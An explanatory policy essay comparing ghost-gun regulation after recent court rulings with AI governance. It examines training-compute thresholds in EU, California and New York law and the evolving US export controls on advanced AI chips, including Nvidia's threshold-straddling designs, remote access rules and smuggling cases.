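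The order is much narrower than the reasoning. O'Connor barred the government from enforcing the two provisions against Defense Distributed, the foundation and the foundation's present and future members, and only for four Defense Distributed products: an unfinished frame for the Colt 1911 type of pistol, a pistol build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. A rival company with an identical kit still needs a licence. O'Connor sided with the government on three other claims, which concerned administrative procedure. Carolyn Schwaar of the 3D-printing magazine All3DP warned in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means* (Schwaar, 2026) that the judge had not legalised printed guns and had left state laws untouched.

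The government has not been eager to defend its 2025 victory. The Justice Department kept arguing for the rule in O'Connor's court, and six days after the ruling it was still considering an appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026). Gun Owners of America, a lobby group, urged it not to appeal. In September, CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) reported that the president had told the department to drop a different gun case, over "gangster weapons". No appeal in the ghost-gun case has been reported since.

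### Did police find fewer ghost guns?

Police reported 92,702 suspected ghost guns to ATF from 2017 to 2023. ATF's earlier yearly counts put about 43,500 of these before 2022, so more than half came in 2022 and 2023, though the split is approximate. Recoveries were therefore higher than ever, but their growth had slowed. They rose 91 percent in 2021 and less than 1 percent in 2023, the first full year of the new rule.

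The flat line after such a climb is consistent with the rule having worked. The date fits, and so does the mechanism, since a company that has to check its buyers loses the customers who cannot pass. Police often recover guns long after they are sold, and kits from the boom of 2020 and 2021 were still turning up as crime guns in 2023, which would hide part of any effect. Better identification by police could also make a real fall look flat.

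Local figures do show declines. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026), a news summary of a release from the California governor's office, reports that the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell 17 percent in 2025 and 37 percent since 2021. The governor was promoting his own gun laws, so the choice of figures is not neutral. The release also reports that gun homicides fell 19 percent in 2025, so a general decline in violence could account for much of the drop in ghost-gun recoveries.

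California also passed its own ban on unserialised parts in June 2022, a few weeks before the federal rule took effect, so a statewide total can't separate the effects of the two. Recoveries fell in Baltimore too, but the federal rule's effect is just as hard to isolate there because Maryland had banned unserialised parts and the city had sued Polymer80. Recoveries of one maker's guns fell more strikingly, by 43 percent from 2022 to 2024, but this is weaker evidence about ghost guns in general. When a company loses lawsuits or customers, police will recover fewer of its guns whether its former buyers give up, go to a competitor or buy a printer.

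The fairest comparison would be between states that had no ghost-gun law of their own and states that did, before and after August 2022, using ghost guns as a share of all guns police recovered. The totals above do not allow that comparison. They are consistent with the rule having ended the growth of the easy trade in complete kits, but they give little support to any estimate of the size of the effect. They also combine guns made from kits with printed guns, so they cannot be used to measure how far one replaced the other.

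### Printers, files and barrels

3D printing is the obvious alternative for people who would otherwise buy unfinished receivers, because the 2022 rule barely applies to it. The rule does not cover the raw plastic that a printer owner starts with. The printed receiver is a firearm once it is complete, and a company that sold it would need a licence, but a person who prints one for personal use is exempt, like any other home gunmaker. Since there is no sale, no seller runs a background check. Widening the definition of a part therefore helps against people who sell it unfinished, but does almost nothing about people who make their own from raw material.

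Several states have restricted other things that a home gunmaker still needs. A 2025 California law will require buyers, from July 2027, to get barrels in person through a licensed dealer. Barrels are hard to print at home, because home printers work mostly in plastic and durable barrels are steel. The law will also burden people who replace a worn barrel on a registered gun. Congress narrowed federal law to one part in 1968 to avoid this kind of record-keeping, although one additional part is far easier to administer than all of them. Federal regulation of barrels would need a new Act, since ATF conceded in the Supreme Court that it has no power over standalone triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines.

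New Jersey made it unlawful to distribute computer files for printing guns to people without a gunmaker's licence. The company Defense Distributed has challenged the law as a restriction on speech. In an earlier dispute over such files, the Justice Department settled with the company in 2018 and let it publish its designs online, but a federal judge held the settlement illegal the next year. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey, but on limited grounds. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case* (2026) explains that the company had not given the judges enough detail about its code for them to decide whether the First Amendment protects it.

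That leaves the main question undecided, and the Supreme Court may take it up. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation filed their petition in August. New Jersey waived its right to reply, but the Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-184* (2026), shows that the justices asked for a reply anyway, which they do when at least one of them wants to look more closely. Even a complete victory for New Jersey would bind only people within reach of its courts, and a file posted once can be copied anywhere.

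California has also targeted the printer itself with Assembly Bill 2047, which is meant to make a printer, or software connected to it, recognise a gun part and refuse to print it. The state Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 18 on 4 September, and *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the signing on 26 September. The version that passed delays the requirement to block gun parts. *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a waiting period that runs to 1 July 2027. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that the main duty cannot start until the standards organisation ASTM acts, and that printers already in use are exempt.

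The law exempts every machine that people own today. Its dependence on ASTM is a sensible precaution, because nobody has shown that the detection works. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, objects that gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless ones. A hand drill looks something like a pistol, so software strict enough to stop the pistol will also stop the drill, and software that lets the drill through gives a designer a shape to imitate. Stevenson writes for the printing trade, which does not want the duty, but the argument holds for any check that judges an object by its outline.

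New York has passed its own printer law and is preparing to apply it. Schwaar sees a further problem there, because the state wants software to distinguish gun parts from pieces of plastic while judges still disagree about where the line is. O'Connor's ruling does not bind New York, but a manufacturer would still have to decide in advance where its software draws that line for every object a customer might print.

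### What a wider definition cost

The law is clearer for sellers of complete kits than it was before 2022. A company that ships everything needed for a pistol, including a frame that takes minutes to finish, is selling a firearm, and only a constitutional ruling like O'Connor's can change that. Companies can no longer avoid the Act by arguing that they sold only inoperable parts.

The law has become less certain for parts further from a finished gun. Before 2022, a maker could compare a part with ATF's earlier letters and be fairly confident of the answer. Now the maker has to guess how officials will weigh eight factors, and the answer can change with the instructions on a website. ATF gave up the sharper line because sellers had found it easy to design parts that fell just outside it, and a firm number of minutes or machining steps would have let them do so again. The vaguer test discourages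 this, but it also puts at risk the honest maker Kavanaugh had in mind. ATF can reduce that risk by classifying samples quickly and publishing the results. It could have done the same for the AR-15, but it answered private letters for fifty years instead.

The litigation has also created uncertainty about the duties of gun dealers, as well as the definition of a receiver. Jeremiah Deare was convicted in Louisiana of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence and sentenced to 97 months. He argued that the licence requirement itself violates the Second Amendment, but the trial judge refused to dismiss the charges. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit set aside that refusal in *United States v. Deare*. The government had conceded that the Second Amendment covers commercial sales, and the trial court must now reconsider whether the licence and record-keeping rules can stand. The Fifth Circuit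 would also hear any appeal from O'Connor's ruling. If it eventually holds that history does not support licensing gun dealers, the legal definition of a receiver will matter much less.

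## Can a threshold of training compute pick out the models that matter?

ATF declined to put a number on "readily" because sellers would have designed products that fell just short of it. Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI did choose a number, and the heaviest duties begin once a training run passes that many floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer therefore does not have to guess how an official will weigh eight factors. But lawmakers care about what a model can do, and the total measures how much arithmetic went into training it.

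### How to count a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating the total. One method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second (H) and the utilisation (U), which is the share of that peak speed the chips reach on average:

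C = N × L × H × U

One example in the annex is an image generator that took 200,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips, or 720 million seconds. The hours are summed across chips, so 1,000 chips running for 200 hours count the same as 100 chips running for 2,000. The European Commission puts the A100's peak speed at 300 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50 percent utilisation. The total is 7.2 × 10⁸ × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 10²³ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵.

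A newer Nvidia chip, the H100, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 234 days to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in American state laws. With 100,000 H100s, reaching 10²⁶ would take about 23 days.

The other method estimates compute from the model's design instead of the hardware. For a standard language model, the developer multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six, a rule of thumb for how many operations each parameter requires per token.

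Providers may use any method to estimate training compute that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. A company can therefore declare 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

### The thresholds in law

After President Trump repealed the federal order of 2023, California and New York wrote its threshold of 10²⁶ operations into their own laws.

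| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

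In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also classify a model this way by its own decision. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), published in October, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵. It adds that such thresholds govern what developers must do but barely address who may then use the model.

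California regulates AI developers in two tiers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. A company that stays below 10²⁶ has none of these duties, however high its revenue.

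New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The original covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute, and models distilled from them. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), explains that the amendment dropped both the cost test and the distillation clause and copied California's definition almost word for word. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large developers, and that on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

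### A crude filter and its critics

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence of using such a threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that more compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring more risk. None of these links is exact, so compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Defenders of a compute threshold argue that a regulator needs a measure it can use before the model exists. Developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the total compute before they start, but nobody can test the abilities of an unfinished model. The regulator can therefore demand strong security during training, when thieves could already steal the weights. A cloud company can check the compute figure without seeing the model's design or data. The threshold also spares small firms, since at 2024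 rental prices a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure like training compute should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that any further duties should depend on the test results. European law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services, whatever those risks are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that registering a harmless model does little damage, and that thresholds may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

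The best-known critic, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She objected that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, that small models were overtaking much larger ones, and that the laws did not specify how to count compute. She also observed that no model then in use exceeded 10²⁶, so the American threshold was based on a guess about future models.

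Some of this is out of date. The Commission's annex specifies in detail how to count compute, and California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving a model after its main training run. But a European provider must also count the compute it spends generating private training data with another model, including discarded samples, and California's definition does not mention that compute.

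By the arithmetic above, the largest training runs described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* pass the American line of 10²⁶ too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the last. A regulator could then spend most of its time on models that nobody considers advanced any more.

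Hooker's point about small models has held up best, and it exposes a weakness in using compute as a first filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer fills in some forms and the evaluation clears it, but a dangerous model that the filter misses goes unevaluated. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold, though someone has to notice the model first. California has no such power. In SB 53, its legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and left that problem to future legislation.

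### Matching an older model with less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. They remove duplicates and low-quality material from the training data and design models that learn more from each operation. Hooker gives the example of Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms the older BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen about fourfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or about 1.4-fold growth a year, which leaves a nearly threefold yearly gain from better methods. Epoch AI researchers reached a similar rate in 2024 by comparing language models from 2012 to 2023, finding that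 the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At a threefold rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training one year takes about 3 × 10²⁴ the next and 10²⁴ after a little over two years. These estimates use data up to 2024, and the rate may have changed since.

Two well-documented models show the effect. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and gave its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU line. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 that December. DeepSeek's technical report, revised in February 2025, says that V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Counting only the active parameters, the Commission's formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The report also gives the training time as 2.788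 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, whose peak speed equals the H100's. At 50 percent utilisation, the hardware method gives about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both estimates are below the EU line.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It made R1 from V3 mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to problems it had reasoned through at length. The company later reported in *Nature* that this training took an additional 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3 had needed. The scores below are the percentages DeepSeek published for all three models.

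| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3–5 × 10²⁴ | About 5% more than V3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.3 |

DeepSeek's V3, released five months after the Llama model, equalled it on general knowledge and beat it on science and mathematics with about a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek chose the tests, and benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the EU count excludes compute used to train a parent model. Even so, a regulator relying only on the 10²⁵ threshold would have examined the weaker model and missed the stronger ones.

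Heim and Koessler had anticipated the general problem, and replied that a developer cannot simply use less compute and keep the same abilities, because at any given moment less compute makes a worse model. That is true of one developer with one set of methods, but it does not help a regulator who set a fixed threshold in 2024 and still applies it years later.

### Abilities gained after the main training run

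Training compute is also an imperfect measure of capability because a model can improve after most of the counted compute has been used. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompting and access to tools such as a search engine can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the original compute, and took 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

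Heim and Koessler advised against counting the compute used for fine-tuning, since many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would all have to remeasure it. The EU, California and New York included it, and Cooley warns that later modifications could push a model over the threshold when its original training run did not. Counting it does little to close the gap between compute and ability. Suppose a model is trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fine-tuning and tools then improve it as much as ten times the training compute would have. It now performs like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but if fine-tuning adds 1 percent to its compute, its official total is only 2.02 × 10²⁴.

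Inference creates a larger gap. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and scored higher on a mathematics test the more computation it used. Earlier research had suggested that ten times more inference often improves a model about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) turns this into a rule of thumb, adding 0.7 to the exponent of the pre-training compute for every tenfold increase in inference. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, the exponent becomes 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above every legal threshold, although its own training compute is below all of them.

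Extra inference helps most on tasks where a computer can check the solution, such as programming and mathematics, and many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of computation. Ord thought a GPT-4-level model could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference. But these limits were rising quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model improving on a set of abstract puzzles while using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The user also pays for the extra computation on every task, so few people could run a model this way all day. That cost should somewhat limit widespread misuse, but it would do much less to stop a person who needs good answers to only a few questions.

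None of the threshold regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty based on inference. Ord explains that adding one would be difficult. A training threshold identifies dangerous models, and a developer can know in advance whether a model qualifies, but the amount of inference depends on how people use the model. The same model may use a thousand times more computation on one question than on the next. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long inference, though he admits this would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

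A threshold can more easily cover computation at the developer's own site. When a company runs one model extensively to generate training data for another, the European rules count that compute towards the new model's total. Ord expected such methods to become important, and to the extent that they do, compute shifts back to where regulators measure it.

Another problem is that the thresholds apply to individual models, while a product may combine several, with one planning a task, others carrying out the steps and another checking the results. The Commission counts the compute behind both models if a developer merges their weights into one, but if the models remain separate and exchange messages, each has its own total, and all of them may fall below the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids this problem by defining frontier AI as models and systems whose general performance is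 within a year of the best available.

That definition comes closer to what regulators care about. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) takes the same objection further, criticising security policy for defining the frontier by FLOP and chip speeds instead of by effects in real use. But a developer cannot know before training how a model will score, and a definition relative to the best model changes whenever a competitor releases a better one. Hooker's proposal has a similar drawback. She would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the year's models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it would still cover only the top few even if every model on the market had become dangerous.

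Heim and Koessler leave open whether the threshold should go up or down. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because abilities that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP now need less. Cheaper computation and growing experience with harmless large models are reasons to raise it, so that officials do not spend their time on ordinary products. The threshold should rise if the law is meant to follow the most advanced developers, and fall if it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether developers can tell early, and outsiders can verify, who is covered. Those criteria favour compute, for the reasons Heim and Koessler gave.

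### Drift or design?

Most of the gap between compute and ability, like the split receiver, did not arise from attempts to escape regulation. Colt did not design the AR-15 to escape the Gun Control Act, and AI researchers look for better training methods because they want cheaper and stronger models, not to escape the AI Act. Heim and Koessler call this "natural progress rather than active circumvention". Similarly, developers turned to long inference when, by Ord's account, larger pre-training runs seemed to bring only modest gains. A product made of several cooperating models even has the form of a split receiver, because its functions are divided among parts and no part meets the definition.

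A developer could also stop a run just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave the customer to add the remaining ability through fine-tuning, tools or long inference, much as the buyer of a gun kit finished an incomplete frame or receiver at home. *Beyond Training* summarises an analysis by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. The counting rules also leave openings, such as the Commission's exclusion of the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission excludes it because nobody can reliably distinguish that data from other public data.

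Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that thresholds give developers another incentive to use less compute. At present, that incentive is small compared with the others. At Heim and Koessler's prices, halving a run of 10²⁶ FLOP saves about $35 million, which is reason enough to do it without any law. California's duties consist largely of publishing plans and reporting incidents, and a violation costs at most $1 million. The sellers of unfinished receivers had much more to gain, because the background check they avoided would have turned away some of their customers. If lawmakers attach expensive duties to the threshold, such as a licence or a ban on release, developers' incentive to avoid it will become more like that of the gun sellers.

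No developer is publicly known to have kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid a legal duty. DeepSeek stayed below 10²⁵, but probably not because of the EU limit, since it was short of chips and used at most about half the compute the limit allows. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that trains with less compute for legal reasons from one that does so to save money. A cluster of models just under 10²⁵ would be stronger evidence of avoidance, but finding one would require reliable totals, and the law relies on developers to supply them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' statements about compute.

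Nvidia has already designed hardware to fit a regulatory limit. After the American chip controls of October 2022, it made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that kept it within the performance limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

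## Can control of advanced chips keep computing power out of reach?

Nvidia sold the H800 in China for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Since 2022, officials have repeatedly set a technical limit, then moved it after Nvidia designed a chip that fell just inside it. Sellers of unfinished receivers similarly kept their products just short of the point at which ATF would classify them as firearms.

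### Who makes the chips

The supply chain for AI chips runs through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to the processor so that data moves quickly between them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to these foreign companies by covering goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. All leading chip factories use such equipment, so TSMC has to comply with the controls much as Nvidia does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

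Restricted buyers can get advanced chips even from a supply chain this narrow. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits). TSMC made the dies and faced a fine of about $1 billion.

### The first definition

The October 2022 rule set one limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and another on how fast it calculates. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, a page on a technical blog (Chiao, 2023), lists the first as 600 gigabytes per second and the second as 4,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Nvidia therefore cut the H800's connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, from the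 H100's 900, and left its calculating speed at more than three times the limit.

Officials cared about connections because thousands of chips train a large model together and exchange results constantly, so slow links leave them idle. DeepSeek's engineers recovered much of the lost time. Their technical report on V3 describes reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between machines. Officials acknowledged in the replacement rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that chips outside the first definition "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

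### Performance and density

The October 2023 rule dropped the limit on connections and introduced two new measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest figure that any of them gives. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the rule combined the measures as follows.

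| TPP | Performance density | What a seller to China had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the government, which could object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the government, which could object |
| Anything lower | Anything lower | Nothing under this rule |

Nvidia responded with the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with many processing units switched off, so the two chips have the same area.

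| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | Licence | Free to sell |

The research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia's new chips as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20 was 32 points below the performance threshold of 2,400 and slightly below the density threshold of 3.2. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the chip would have needed a notification.

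Density matters because it does not change when a designer splits a chip. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could combine four to replace one H100. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence. The bureau said it adopted the density measure to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips. A split chip, unlike a split receiver, still meets the legal definition unless its TPP falls below 1,600. An H100 cut into ten chips would escape the rule, with a TPP of 1,582 each, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

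The rule does not limit how many weak chips a customer buys. Seven H20s have a combined TPP of 16,576, a little more than one H100, though they need more electricity, space and connections. The 2023 definition was written mainly for training and did not measure memory. Memory speed often limits a chip during inference, when it runs a finished language model. The H20 complied with the definition, but it has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and moves 4 terabytes per second, more than the original H100 on both counts. SemiAnalysis calculated that the H20 would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference.

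### Licences granted and withdrawn

From 2025 the US government changed its decisions on which chips could be sold to China more often than it changed its definitions of controlled chips. It barred sales of the H20 in April 2025 and promised licences three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 has the H100's processor and better memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's.

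The Bureau of Industry and Security formally changed its policy on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips. They now decide case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which adds memory to the test. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

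Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that policy changes of this kind could shrink the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This estimate reflects what the law permits, and actual sales may be lower. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China in the two months after Trump's announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing had also been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's reduced-performance chips, partly to keep customers for domestic ones.

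### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid the definitions by renting chips in another country. Export law mainly governs the movement of goods, and an engineer in Beijing who logs in to a computer in Malaysia does not move any goods. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 4.8 petabytes of training data. They then used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and planned to carry the finished model home.

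The bureau had known about this route since 2023, when it cited credible reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers to comment on know-your-customer checks. Since then it has required a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters in China. In guidance of 31 May 2026 it reminded sellers that this includes foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used units in countries such as Malaysia to acquire advanced processors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance let "bona fide operators" of existing data centres carry on but did not define the phrase. Neither the licence requirement nor the guidance covered Chinese customers who rented computing power in somebody else's data centre.

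A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The supplier must check where each customer's ultimate parent company is based, and the rule also applies when a centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Centres that served them before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

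The threshold equals 758 H100s. At the 50 percent utilisation assumed in the last section, that many chips would need about ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's cutoff for models, and more than eight years to reach 10²⁶. They could do the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used would be 2.7 times the threshold, and the 300 servers in Malaysia would be about three times the threshold if each held the usual eight H100s. The rule therefore stops a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, but leaves room to train a capable smaller model.

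Officials wrote an aggregation rule to stop providers from dividing a large contract among several sites. It counts data centres together if they are linked, meaning networked to share resources and balance work as one. The rule is harder to apply to a customer who rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated providers. No single provider would see the total, and the rule may depend on whether the customer's own connections between the sites make them "linked". Checking customers across all providers would close that gap, but rival companies or their governments would have to share customer lists.

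The US rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The exemption makes commercial sense, but similar chips can train a language model, so a provider has to notice if a customer changes what it runs. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after officials released the rule.

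### Smuggling

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. Prosecutors said workers in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A month earlier prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 older A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a company that presented itself as a property business.

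Court cases cover only the smugglers who are caught. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on indirect evidence such as online resale offers and reports of individual deals. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would provide as much processing power as 935,000 H20s. Smuggling on that scale could have added about as much training capacity as the legal trade.

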